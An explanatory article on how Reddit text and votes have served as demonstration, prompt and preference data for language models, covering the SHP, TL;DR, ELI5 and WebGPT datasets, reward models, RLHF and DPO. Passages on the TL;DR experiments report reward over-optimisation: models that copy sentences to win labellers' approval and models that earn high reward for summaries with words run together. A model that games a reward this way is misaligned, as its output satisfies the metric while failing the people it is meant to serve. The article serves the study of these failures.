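# Reddit posts and votes as preference and fine-tuning data for language models

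## What does Reddit record, and how can it become training data?

Reddit is a discussion website that opened in 2005. People post questions, links and stories there, reply to one another, and vote each other's contributions up or down. Developers of language models (the programs behind chatbots, which generate text by predicting one word or word fragment at a time) have used both the text, which people wrote for others to read, and the public votes on it. The text can serve as examples of good summaries or explanations, and the votes may indicate which of two answers people prefer. How well they indicate this depends on what a vote records, which in turn depends on how the site works.

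### A thread as data

Reddit consists of many thousands of topic forums called subreddits, such as r/AskCulinary and r/explainlikeimfive, each with its own members, rules and moderators. A registered user submits a post to a subreddit, and others comment. *The anatomy of Reddit* (Medvedev, Lambiotte and Delvenne, 2018) describes the resulting thread as a tree, with the post as the root and each comment attached to the post or comment it replies to. Direct replies to the post are called top-level comments. In a question forum, these are mostly answers, while the comments below them contain thanks, corrections, jokes or digressions. This is a good reason to keep only the top-level comments, as Ethayarajh, Zhang and colleagues at Stanford did when they built the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP).

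In one SHP record, a cook on r/AskCulinary wants to take apart ten pounds of raspberries and has been using tweezers. One commenter suggests Pectinex, an enzyme that breaks down cellulose. Another explains that raspberry stains fade within weeks. The record also includes the subreddit's name, the time each comment was posted, to the second, and each comment's score. The score is the number of upvotes minus the number of downvotes, plus one for the vote Reddit automatically casts for the author. A comment that 12 readers voted up and 3 voted down has a score of 10.

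Reddit does not publish who voted, in what order the votes came, or how many people read a comment without voting, all of which would help in interpreting a score. The archives that researchers use also have gaps. Medvedev and colleagues report that around a quarter of the archived material comes from accounts that no longer exist. Where an author deleted a comment or a moderator removed it, only a placeholder remains.

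Researchers gathered much of this material through Reddit's public API, which lets outside programs request data. Reddit is now closing it, and public access will end in March 2027, according to *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (Rijo, 2026). *Reddit Is Further Locking Itself Down* (Heer, 2026) quotes a Reddit administrator who says that Reddit will start removing unregistered apps on January 12. Anyone without an agreement with Reddit will find it hard to build new datasets of this kind.

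### What voters reward and what readers see

In its etiquette guide, "reddiquette", Reddit asks users to upvote what adds to the conversation, to downvote what adds nothing or is off topic, and not to downvote merely out of dislike. Nothing enforces this, and voters click an arrow without giving a reason. Pew Research Center defines voting more loosely, as a way for users to indicate their opinion of something they have read, which is probably closer to how people vote. An upvote can mean that an answer is correct, that it is funny, or that the voter agrees with it.

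Votes also determine what later readers see. In 2009 Reddit introduced a comment order named "Best". The xkcd cartoonist Randall Munroe, quoted in Stack Overflow's *alternate sorting orders* (2009), explains that it ranks comments by the share of voters who approve, but discounts shares based on few votes. *A decade later, Reddit's comment sorting still fails to do its job* (2019) gives the exact method, which is to sort by the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for the proportion of upvotes.

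In Munroe's example, one comment has a single upvote, another has 10 upvotes and 1 downvote, and a third has 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes. Their raw approval rates are 100%, 91% and 67%. The standard formula, the Wilson score interval, gives lower bounds of about 0.21, 0.62 and 0.54. "Best" therefore ranks the second comment first and the one with a single upvote last. Ranking by net votes would instead put the third comment first, because it has 20 net votes and the second has 9. A dataset that takes its labels from scores can therefore mark a comment as preferred even though "Best" would rank it lower.

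Accounts differ on whether the default comment order is *Best* or a ranking by score. *What Is Reddit?*, an introduction to the site, describes the highest-scoring comments as appearing at the top unless the reader chooses another order. Glenski and Weninger (2016), in *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, describe the same ranking among comments that share a parent. Outsiders cannot settle the question by reading the public code. According to *sticky comment experiment results worldnews.01.31.2017* (2017), an analysis of an experiment on r/worldnews, a Reddit employee confirmed by email that the live scoring and post-ranking code differs from the version the company had made public.

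Under either rule, more people have the chance to see and vote on a comment near the top. Glenski and Weninger note that Reddit shows only the top 200 comments by default, although popular posts often attract thousands. Comments with more downvotes than upvotes may not appear, depending on a reader's settings.

The vote counts Reddit displays are not always accurate either. For years Reddit "fuzzed" its totals of upvotes and downvotes, altering the displayed counts so that people who ran voting bots could not tell whether their votes had registered. This misled ordinary readers too. The Daily Dot quotes a Reddit employee, Chad Birch, who said that the fake downvotes made very popular posts drift towards an apparent approval of 55 percent. Reddit removed the separate totals in 2014. According to Glenski and Weninger, the company had certified that post scores were accurate while the totals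 were fuzzed, but after the change its administrators vouched only for the rankings. They knew of no similar fuzzing of comment scores during their experiment, which ended before the change. If displayed comment scores are slightly off, a one-point gap between comments may not reflect a real difference in votes, though a gap of hundreds of points still would.

Since 2013, moderators have also been able to hide each comment's score for up to a day after it is posted (Tausczik and Cupani, 2020, *How Collaborative Filtering Shapes Discussion on Reddit*). Two comments with equal scores may therefore differ in whether people could see the score when they voted.

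### From examples to rewards

A language model first learns from a large, mixed body of text. Developers then narrow its behaviour through supervised fine-tuning. They collect demonstration data, meaning examples of the text they want the model to produce, and adjust the model to give those examples a higher probability. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes two weaknesses in this method. The training objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as choosing the wrong synonym. It also rewards the model for imitating poor demonstrations along with good ones.

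Preferences offer a way round this, because people can often tell which of two responses is better without being able to write the ideal one. A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label that marks the better response. From many such pairs developers train a reward model, which is usually a language model with its last layer replaced so that it outputs a single number for each response. The usual link between these numbers and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, write in this form:

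P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Suppose the reward model gives response A a reward of 1.5 and response B a reward of 0.5. The difference is 1, and sigmoid(1) is about 0.73, so the model assigns a 73% probability to A carrying the label. Training penalises the model by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual label. The penalty is 0.31 if the label is A and 1.31 if it is B. If it is B, training lowers r_A and raises r_B. Only the difference between rewards affects the penalty, so a reward of 1.5 has no meaning by itself. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by shifting all rewards so that the human-written reference summaries average zero.

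The calculation is the same whether the label comes from a hired reader's choice or from a gap between two Reddit scores. This makes votes very easy to use, but also makes it easy to forget that they are a different kind of evidence.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) puts the reward model to work. The language model writes responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores each one, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. Since the reward model only approximates human preference, a language model that chases its scores without restraint may end up producing odd text that happens to score well. Stiennon and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty:

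R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

Here x is the post, y is the summary, r is the reward model's score, π_RL is the probability that the model in training gives the summary, and π_SFT is the probability that the fine-tuned model gave it before reinforcement learning. The penalty grows as π_RL rises relative to π_SFT, and β sets how strongly. A simpler way to use the reward model, with no further training, is to generate several responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest reward, which Wang and colleagues describe as best-of-N sampling.

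Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the language model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model. It replaces r_A and r_B in the Bradley-Terry formula with a scaled version of that same log-ratio, computed from the language model itself.

### Demonstrations, prompts and labels

Researchers who say that they trained a model on Reddit may mean any of three things, and confusion between them is common.

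Reddit text can serve as demonstrations for a model to imitate. Many users end a long post with a short summary marked TL;DR ("too long; didn't read"), and a model can learn to write the summary from the post. Völske and colleagues published a large collection of such posts in 2017. In 2018 Fan, Lewis and Dauphin collected prompts and stories from r/WritingPrompts, a subreddit where one user posts a premise and others write stories from it. *ELI5* (Fan, Jernite and colleagues, 2019) took questions and answers from r/explainlikeimfive, whose members try to explain things in terms a five-year-old could follow. It used votes as a filter, keeping a question only if the question and at least one of its answers each had a score of at least two. The highest-scoring answer became the reference text. In 63% of the threads at least one other answer also passed the threshold, but a model that imitates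 only the top answer gets no information about how the answers compared.

Researchers may also use only the posts from Reddit, as prompts, and pay people to compare the responses. Stiennon and colleagues did this with a filtered set of 123,169 TL;DR posts. They first fine-tuned models on the Reddit users' own summaries of their posts. They then gathered more summaries, most of them from models, and recruited labellers through the freelancing platform Upwork and two labelling services to choose the better of two. Reddit supplied the posts and some of the summaries, but its votes determined none of the labels. "Human preferences on Reddit data" accurately describes this dataset but could easily mislead someone who expects votes.

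SHP takes its preference labels from votes, not from people hired to compare responses. The preferred comment is the one with the higher score, subject to a rule about which comment was posted first. Wang and colleagues, mostly from Alibaba's Qwen team, also turned votes into labels. They sampled pairs of responses with different net votes from Reddit and two other forums, and trained test models on 800,000 pairs from each forum.

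| Dataset | Use of Reddit | Date | Size | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TL;DR summaries | Text as demonstrations | 2017 | About 3 million posts | No preference label; the post's author wrote the summary |
| TL;DR comparisons | Posts as prompts | 2020 | 64,832 comparisons | Hired labellers |
| WritingPrompts | Text as demonstrations | 2018 | About 300,000 stories | No preference label; a user wrote the story |
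| ELI5 | Text as demonstrations | 2019 | 272,000 threads | No preference label; votes select the reference answer |
| SHP | Votes as preference label | 2023 | 385,563 pairs | Difference between two comment scores |

### A score and a judgment

A Reddit score adds up the votes of people who chose to vote. Each voter reacts to one comment at a time, by whatever criterion comes to mind, and may never have seen the comment it is later paired with. A vote-based dataset can therefore record A as preferred to B even if no one compared the two. A labeller, by contrast, is assigned to read two responses and compare them by a stated criterion, even when the topic is dull. For Stiennon and colleagues, the criterion was how faithfully a summary conveys the post to someone who can read only the summary.

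In Munroe's example, a comment with 40 upvotes and 20 downvotes has a higher net score than one with 10 upvotes and 1 downvote, even though a third of its voters disapproved of it, compared with one in eleven for the other. The higher-scoring comment may have helped many more people, or it may only have reached many more. The score alone can't distinguish these explanations because it doesn't include how many people saw each comment.

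The Stanford team describes SHP's labels as collective preferences, in contrast to the individual preferences in HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which people judged machine-written responses. The team also warns that the labels might have been different if people had voted independently, without seeing the current score.

Votes can also have advantages over a labeller's judgment. A labeller is one person, often with no special knowledge of baking or contract law, and two labellers given the same pair can disagree. A high score in a specialist subreddit may pool the views of dozens of people who do know the subject. SHP also obtained hundreds of thousands of labels without paying labellers. The central question is how closely the sum of these voluntary votes matches the choices individual people would make if they read both responses and had to pick the more helpful one.

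## How did Reddit authors' own summaries become a test bed for learning from human feedback?

One of the most widely used preference datasets built on Reddit contains no votes and began with the TL;DR summaries that Völske and colleagues collected in 2017, in a corpus named Webis-TLDR-17. Such summaries are easy to collect automatically because the "TL;DR" marker separates them from the text they summarise. Hugging Face, a site where researchers share models and datasets, lists 3,848,330 posts in the corpus, averaging 270 words of content and 28 words of summary. Webis (2019), the research group behind the corpus, gives a lower figure of 3 million pairs.

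Researchers wanted such pairs because most existing reference summaries consisted largely of text copied from the source, and a model trained on those learns to select sentences. TL;DR authors use their own words, so their summaries give a model examples of abstractive summarisation. Webis acknowledges that nobody controls what kind of summary an author writes. The posts are informal and full of slang, and a TL;DR may be a fair summary, a question to readers or a joke.

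### A model that learned to copy

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used the corpus to test whether a model could learn to summarise from people's choices. They gave OpenAI's language model GPT-2 a Reddit post followed by "TL;DR:" and let it write up to 75 tokens (words or word fragments). Labellers hired through Scale AI picked the best of four candidate summaries. The team trained a reward model on about 60,000 of these choices, retraining it repeatedly as new choices came in during reinforcement learning.

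The labellers preferred the model's summaries to the Reddit authors' own on 96% of posts. The researchers found this figure worrying because the model was mostly copying rather than composing summaries. It copied whole sentences from the post 71% of the time. It rarely copied the openings of posts that began with a greeting or filler such as "hi" or "so". It began its summary with the post's first three words 0.2% of the time on those posts, compared with 28.3% across all posts. Even so, a rule that took the first three sentences of every post did slightly better, beating the trained model on 55% of posts.

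The one advantage of copying is that sentences taken from a post usually remain true. The researchers checked 30 summaries from each model. 26 of the copying model's summaries made only claims that the post supported, compared with 8 from a model fine-tuned on the Reddit authors' summaries. The labellers had instructions to penalise inaccuracy and redundancy but not copying, so the reward model was likely to favour copying.

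This does not explain why labellers also preferred copied sentences to summaries that people had written. Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some labellers were taking a shortcut. Labellers can quickly see whether a sentence appears in the post, but they have to read the post carefully to check a paraphrase. If so, the reward model had learned the labellers' habits along with their idea of a good summary, and reinforcement learning then amplified both.

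### Choosing the posts

Stiennon and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, tried again in 2020 with larger models, cleaner data and much closer supervision of the labellers. They first cut the corpus from about 3 million posts to 123,169.

They deleted nearly 20,000 exact duplicates and discarded summaries of comments rather than posts. They then kept only subreddits that a general reader could follow. They dropped updates to earlier posts, which make little sense alone, as well as posts on topics such as graphic sex or suicide and posts longer than 512 tokens. This left 287,790 posts. Finally, they removed some summaries for profanity and all those shorter than 24 or longer than 48 tokens (very roughly 18 and 36 English words).

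The length limit was meant to keep later comparisons fair. Labellers may prefer a longer summary simply because it covers more of the post, and models trained on their preferences tended to write close to the maximum length. Restricting the Reddit authors' summaries to the same range gave the team enough summaries of similar length from both authors and models to separate length from quality. Very short summaries also tended to be bad. The finished reward model scored the summaries removed by the filters lower on average than those that remained, and the gap made their odds of being preferred about 1.6 times worse. The authors' summaries in this dataset are therefore better than a random sample of TL;DRs.

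The filtered set also covers a narrow range of topics. About two thirds of the posts in its training portion concern relationships or relationship advice. These training posts come from 29 subreddits, but r/relationships alone supplies 54% of them. r/AskReddit supplies 13%, r/legaladvice under 2%, and r/Cooking 0.1%.

### From labellers' choices to a trained model

The team fine-tuned GPT-3-style models with 1.3 billion and 6.7 billion parameters on the Reddit authors' summaries. These supervised models generated many of the summaries that labellers later compared, and were also the starting point for the reward models and for reinforcement learning.

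During paid training, labellers could see which summary the researchers had chosen and why. Their written instructions described Reddit and translated its slang, which shows that these judges were far from ordinary members of the subreddits. Before reading a post, a labeller wrote down what each of two summaries seemed to mean. This exposed ambiguities that are easy to miss once one knows the story. The labeller then read the post and marked a preference between the summaries on a nine-point scale of confidence. The instructions gave more weight to clarity, accuracy and capturing the essence of the post than to brevity and style.

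Even careful labellers had to make difficult trade-offs. In one post, a woman whose mother left when she was 14 worries that she will break down while shopping for a wedding dress with her future mother-in-law. One summary mentions both the dress and her trouble with the bridal party, but wrongly describes her as unsure whether to try on dresses at all. The other accurately reports her fear of crying and causing offence but leaves out most of the situation. Four labellers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. Most comparisons went to a single labeller, so in a case like this the recorded preference would have depended on which labeller received it.

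The paper reports 64,832 comparisons, but the training portion of the released dataset has 92,858, according to *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024). This is why later papers usually cite 93,000 pairs. Some pairs compare a model's summary with the Reddit author's, and others compare summaries from two models.

The team trained a reward model on these choices, then used proximal policy optimisation (PPO) to train the summarising model to score higher on it, with the penalty for moving away from the supervised model. PPO limits how much the model changes in each update. The training used a million of the model's own summaries. Because this stage needed no reference summaries, it could use the larger set of 287,790 posts.

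The experiment shows what a model can learn from trained judges reading Reddit posts. It provides no evidence about whether upvotes identify good writing, because neither the filters nor the comparisons used Reddit scores.

### What the feedback achieved

Labellers preferred the summary from the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback over the Reddit author's own on 61% of posts. The figure was 43% for a supervised model ten times that size and about 70% for the 6.7-billion-parameter model trained on feedback.

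Part of this advantage came from the feedback models writing longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues estimated how much by fitting a logistic regression that predicted labellers' choices from which model or person had written each summary and the logarithm of the ratio of the two lengths. Setting that logarithm to zero gives the expected preference between summaries of equal length. With this adjustment, the larger model's win rate against the authors' own summaries fell by about five points, to roughly 65%. Length also accounted for about a third of the gap between the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model and the supervised model of the same size.

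When labellers rated single summaries from 1 to 7, they gave the larger feedback model's summaries a 7 for overall quality 45% of the time, compared with 23% for the Reddit authors' summaries and 20% for the supervised model's. The clearest improvement was in coverage, meaning how much of the important information the summary included.

Copying was also less of a problem in the 2020 study. Simple copying rules did poorly on Reddit posts, whereas Ziegler and colleagues had found that labellers preferred a post's first three sentences to its author's summary 97% of the time. Better training of the labellers probably explains much of the difference, although the 2020 team also filtered the posts and summaries differently. The two studies clearly show that hired labellers' preferences depend a good deal on how researchers collect them.

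The reward model had learned more than surface features. When the team swapped the roles of the people in a summary, for example so that the boyfriend's actions became the girlfriend's, the larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. It was also biased towards longer summaries. When a human editor had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model scored the edited version higher in 62.6% of cases, while human evaluators preferred it in 76.4%.

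Training on Reddit posts also helped the model summarise news. Labellers gave the larger feedback model an average of 5.25 out of 7 on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, which it had never learned to summarise. The supervised Reddit model scored 4.41. A model of the same size fine-tuned on the news sites' own summaries scored 5.40, with summaries nearly twice as long. This makes it less likely that the feedback model had only become good at summarising relationship posts. However, the first three sentences of the article scored highest, at 6.23, which is one reason the team had chosen Reddit posts as the main test.

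The experiment also showed how the method fails. Using an earlier reward model, the team trained a series of models with progressively weaker penalties for departing from the starting model. A little optimisation produced summaries that labellers liked better. With more, the reward model's scores kept rising while the labellers' preference eventually fell. Huang and colleagues found the same problem when they repeated the experiment with smaller models. In two of their training runs, one-billion-parameter models earned high rewards for summaries that ran dozens of words together without spaces. A separate language model acting as judge preferred these to the Reddit authors' summaries less than 20% of the time.

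### How good are the authors' own summaries?

In most of these experiments, a model's win rate is how often its summary is preferred to the one written by the Reddit post's author, so it depends on how good the author's summary is. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* by hiring experienced annotators to write new summaries of posts from the same dataset, with the same 48-token limit. Human evaluators preferred the new summaries to the Reddit authors' own 72.0% of the time, with a standard error of 3.2 points.

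The Bradley-Terry formula allows a rough comparison between the 2020 model and the newly commissioned summaries. If a model beats the Reddit authors 70% of the time, its reward exceeds theirs by ln(0.70/0.30), or about 0.85. Commissioned summaries that beat them 72% of the time have an advantage of ln(0.72/0.28), or about 0.94. The model should then beat the commissioned summaries about 48% of the time, which is sigmoid(0.85 − 0.94). This estimate is rough because the two win rates come from different judges and different posts, but it suggests that the 2020 model wrote about as well as a paid writer making a proper effort, not better than people can. Scheurer and colleagues' best system, based on the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, roughly matched the commissioned summaries, winning 50.8% of comparisons.

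Reddit authors also wrote their TL;DRs for readers who could check the full post for details, whereas the labellers judged summaries on behalf of readers who could not. Stiennon and colleagues print a post by a 20-year-old man who has had a girlfriend but has never been on a date, and who is about to cycle to the beach with someone he met at a festival. In his own TL;DR, he calls it a first date after three years in a relationship. Someone who read only that would probably think his long relationship had just ended. The feedback model's summary describes it as his first date ever and mentions that he wants tips. His TL;DR may have been adequate for readers on r/dating_advice, but it is a poor reference summary.

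An author's summary could also lose marks for including a true detail that was missing from the post, such as one the author remembered only when writing the TL;DR. The labellers' scale capped the accuracy score at 5 out of 7 if a summary contained anything the post did not mention.

### A standard test

The public release of the posts and comparisons let other researchers test a training method without hiring labellers. Huang and colleagues describe TL;DR as one of the most popular benchmarks for RLHF. They point out that summaries are short, which makes training fast, and that bad ones usually have obvious faults.

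Rafailov and colleagues used the Reddit summaries to test DPO in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). They trained GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and had GPT-4 choose between its summaries and the Reddit authors'. GPT-4 chose GPT-J's summary about 61% of the time when the model was trained with DPO and 57% when it was trained with PPO. On news articles, the rates against the reference summaries fell to 36% for DPO and 26% for PPO.

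The GPT-4 judge's choices depended on its prompt. In a direct comparison between DPO and PPO summaries, people preferred DPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's 54% of the time when the prompt's criteria were concision and how well each summary covered the important information. Without concision as a criterion, it chose DPO's only 47% of the time, which would have reversed the result. With that simpler prompt, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did, so the team used the prompt that included concision for its main results. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (2024) reused the team's prompt for judging summaries.

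Language models now also do the labellers' original job of comparing summaries. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2024), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google trained one summarising model on the human comparisons and another on labels from the company's PaLM 2 model, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Human evaluators preferred the model trained on human comparisons to a supervised baseline 73% of the time, and the one trained on AI labels 71% of the time. They split evenly when they compared the two directly. The team estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) prompts an AI labeller with the 2020 instructions' definitions of coherence, accuracy and coverage, in nearly the same words.

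Huang and colleagues tried to reproduce the original results openly and found that the 2020 paper omitted many details that affected the outcome, such as how to score a summary that reaches the length limit before it is finished. They gave these summaries a fixed penalty of −1, which trained the model to finish within the limit. With the missing details in place, larger models again produced better summaries, and GPT-3.5 chose the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries over the Reddit authors' own nearly 80% of the time.

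Papers from 2025 and 2026 still use the dataset, often to study a side effect or weakness of preference training. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Sun, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how varied a model's summaries of the same post are. For Google's Gemma-7B, RLHF cut the proportion of distinct word sequences from 0.36 to 0.12, and their own method raised it only to 0.14. They scored quality with the reward model they had trained against, so the scores could not reveal over-optimisation. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) found that RLHF on the human comparisons sometimes made summaries less faithful to the post. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) flipped 20% to 40% of the labels at random to test which methods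 cope with bad data. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) used the comparisons to test artificial preference data designed to protect privacy.

Other papers only compare methods. *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* (2026) reports a win rate of 68.1% for its new method on Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, against 61.2% for DPO and 57.3% for PPO. The model, data and judge were the same in each case, so this is reasonable evidence that the new method makes better use of the preference data. Win rates from different papers are harder to compare because the model, data or judge may differ.

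| Source | Who or what wrote the summaries | Judge | Win rate against Reddit authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues | GPT-2, 774 million parameters | Labellers | 96% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | GPT-3-style model, 6.7 billion | Labellers | About 70% (65% at equal length) |
| Scheurer and colleagues | Paid human writers | Human evaluators | 72% |
| *Direct Preference Optimization* | GPT-J, 6 billion, trained with DPO | GPT-4 | About 61% |
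| Lee and colleagues | PaLM 2 XS, trained on human labels | Human evaluators | 80% |
| Huang and colleagues | Pythia, 6.9 billion | GPT-3.5 | Nearly 80% |
| *Reinforcement Learning via Value Gradient Flow* | Pythia, 2.8 billion | GPT-4 | 68.1% |

The differences between these figures reflect who judged the summaries, what instructions the judges had and how long the summaries could be, as well as how good the summaries were. The oldest model, which was mostly copying, has the highest figure, but this does not show that summarisation has become worse since 2019.

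A TL;DR result is weak evidence about the models behind current chatbots. The models in these experiments are far smaller, and several date from 2023 or earlier. The task is to summarize one post, probably about a relationship, in at most a few dozen words, and the result is compared with a summary that a paid writer would usually improve on. The posts have also been public for years, so a recent model's initial training data may include both a post and its TL;DR. A strong current model would probably win easily, and its margin would be almost no help in predicting how well it handles a long report or a technical question.

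## What happens when the top-voted answer is treated as the correct one?

The TL;DR experiments used Reddit authors' summaries mostly as a baseline for models to beat. Researchers who study question answering have relied on Reddit more heavily. They treat the highest-scoring answer in a thread as correct, train a model to imitate it, and grade the model by how closely its answers resemble it. The main dataset for this work has been ELI5, which Fan and colleagues at Facebook built from r/explainlikeimfive in 2019.

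### From thread to reference answer

Most question-answering datasets of the time had answers of only a few words. The average answer in TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, is two words long. ELI5 answers average about 130 words, and roughly 45% of the questions begin with "why", so a good answer has to explain something. Fan and colleagues chose r/explainlikeimfive because its members try to write self-contained answers in simple language, which is easier for a model to learn.

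The ELI5 dataset uses Reddit threads up to July 2018 and requires answers to have a score of at least two, which takes only one upvote on top of the author's automatic vote. Even so, when the researchers checked 500 random examples, they judged that 94.5% of the reference answers fully addressed the question. They had only the question, the answer and some related web text to go on, so they probably missed errors that only a specialist would notice.

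The other half of the ELI5 dataset was web text. For each question, the team searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and took the 100 most relevant pages, excluding Reddit. This came to a few hundred thousand words per question, far more than most models could then process. So the team picked the 15 sentences that best matched the question's wording, added the sentence before and after each, and joined the results into a support document averaging 858 words. About 65% of these documents contained the full answer, and 92% contained something relevant. But the Reddit users wrote their answers without seeing these documents, so a model trained on ELI5 has to learn to write from documents by imitating answers that weren't based on them.

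### Measuring shared words

Fan and colleagues graded answers with ROUGE, a family of measures that count how much wording two texts share. ROUGE-1 counts single words and ROUGE-2 counts pairs of adjacent words. ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come in between. If that sequence has L words and the two texts have m and n words, then:

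ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

Papers usually multiply the result by 100. Suppose the top-voted answer to "Why is the sky blue?" is the nine-word sentence "The sky is blue because air scatters blue light."

| Model's answer | Words in the shared sequence | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| The sky is blue because water reflects blue light | 7 | 78 |
| Why is the sky blue | 3 | 43 |
| Short wavelengths bounce around more in the atmosphere | 1 | 12 |

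The false answer scores highest, and repeating the question scores higher than a correct explanation that uses different words. The scores are much closer together for real answers of 100 words or more, but the weakness is the same.

The 2019 results already gave reason for caution about treating the top-voted answer as correct. The best model had a ROUGE-L of 23.1, and so did a simpler language model given only the question. When the simpler model also received the support document, its score fell to 20.5. Asked how jellyfish function without brains, it gave a long answer saying that a nerve is like a muscle but is not a muscle. Crowdworkers preferred the Reddit answer to the best model's answer in over 86% of comparisons.

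### A leaderboard that rewarded useless answers

*Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) describes a system that reached the top of a public ELI5 leaderboard, and shows that this ranking meant little. The leaderboard was part of KILT, a benchmark that pairs ELI5 questions with Wikipedia instead of the original web pages. The system retrieved seven Wikipedia passages related to each question, and a language model with 486 million parameters wrote an answer from the question and the passages. KILT compared this answer with a set of Reddit answers, about 12 per question on average, and scored it against the closest match.

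To test how informative ROUGE-L scores were, Krishna and colleagues also scored two kinds of deliberately useless answer. One was the question repeated five times, and the other was an answer to a different question, picked at random from the training set. They compared these with their own system, two earlier systems that also retrieved documents (RAG and BART + DPR), and the Reddit answers.

| Answer | ROUGE-L, validation questions | ROUGE-L, test questions |
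|---|---|---|
| RAG | 16.1 | 14.1 |
| Random answer from the training set | 16.2 | 15.5 |
| BART + DPR | 18.5 | 17.4 |
| Question copied five times | 20.0 | 16.9 |
| Longest Reddit answer, scored against the others | 21.2 | Not measured |
| Krishna and colleagues' system | 24.4 | 23.2 |

Copying the question scored higher than both earlier systems on the validation questions and higher than one of them on the test questions. The new system also scored higher than the Reddit answers, but when volunteers compared its answers with the longest Reddit answers, they chose the Reddit answer 68% of the time and the system's 14% of the time, and rated the rest as ties.

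Part of the system's advantage came from the length of its answers, which averaged 187 words and scored lower when cut short. Shared wording is also a poor test of answers on Reddit, because someone who answers late can read the earlier answers and may try to add something different. Two good answers in one thread may therefore have few words in common, so an answer that differs from the top-voted one may still be good.

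### Answers that ignored the documents

Krishna and colleagues then replaced the seven retrieved passages with random ones from Wikipedia. ROUGE-L fell only from 24.4 to 24.2. Volunteers who compared the two sets of answers preferred those based on the retrieved passages 40% of the time and those based on random passages 33% of the time, with 27% ties. When a setting made the model's word choices more varied, the volunteers slightly preferred the answers based on random passages, by 37% to 31%. The system was writing fluent answers while barely using the documents it had retrieved.

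One likely reason is the mismatch between answers and passages in the training data. *How Do We Answer Complex Questions* (2022), a study of the structure of long answers, points out that people wrote the ELI5 answers independently and that the Wikipedia passages came later. If an answer shares little with the passages beside it, a model can learn to produce such answers without using the passages.

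The model did learn how Reddit answers sound. Asked why almost all boats are white, it listed reasons, some of them absurd, then added a note beginning "Edit: I forgot to mention" that endorsed points from "the other answers", although there were no other answers and it had edited nothing. Commenters add such notes to keep up with a discussion, but a model trained to imitate their comments learns the notes as part of the answer.

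Krishna and colleagues' second explanation was that the model had already seen many of the questions. Fan and colleagues had tried to prevent this by reserving for the validation and test sets only questions that shared few distinctive words with any other. This filter misses questions that ask the same thing in different words, which are common on a forum where newcomers keep arriving. Krishna and colleagues took 300 validation questions, retrieved the seven most similar training questions for each, and had three crowdworkers judge each pair. They found that 81% of the validation questions had at least one paraphrase in the training set, and all had at least one training question on a similar topic.

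The exact percentage is uncertain because the crowdworkers' agreement was only fair and an automatic paraphrase detector flagged 46% of the same questions. It is also unclear how much the overlap helped. The system's ROUGE-L was 24.3 on questions with a paraphrase in the training set and 24.8 on the rest, although a model repeating memorised answers would presumably do better on the first group. The overlap may have mattered less than the researchers thought, or ROUGE-L may be too crude to detect its effect. The second explanation is quite plausible, since even a random answer scores 16.

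Volunteers strongly preferred the Reddit answers to the model's, so these failures do not show that voters chose bad answers. But the volunteers, mostly computer science graduate students, said they often could not tell whether an answer on an unfamiliar subject was correct. For *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering* (2023), Xu, Song and colleagues therefore hired experts in seven fields to compare answers, including high-voted and low-voted ones from ELI5. No existing automatic measure predicted the experts' preferences, although some tracked narrower qualities such as coherence.

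Researchers have since moved towards judging answers directly. *LFQA-E* (2024) tests 17 measures for long answers and analyses why automatic ones fail. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025), people assessed 2,079 model-written answers for correctness and informativeness. Researchers still use ELI5 as a source of open-ended questions, for example in *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025).

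### Keeping the questions and replacing the answers

Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI (*WebGPT*, 2021) kept the ELI5 questions but did not train on the Reddit answers. They gave GPT-3 a text-only web browser and trained it to issue commands, such as to search Bing, follow a link or quote a passage. Once it had collected enough quotations, it wrote an answer with citations. They measured quality mainly by which answers people preferred, partly because of Krishna and colleagues' findings about ROUGE-L.

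Paid contractors provided their training data, which consisted of about 6,200 demonstrations of researching and answering a question and about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of model-written answers. ELI5 was the source of the questions for 92% of the demonstrations and 98% of the comparisons. Each comparison took about ten minutes because the contractors were told to check whether a reliable source or common knowledge supported each claim. The team trained a reward model on the comparisons. In its best system, a 175-billion-parameter model wrote 64 answers to each question, and the system kept the one with the highest reward. As in the TL;DR comparisons, none of the labels came from Reddit votes.

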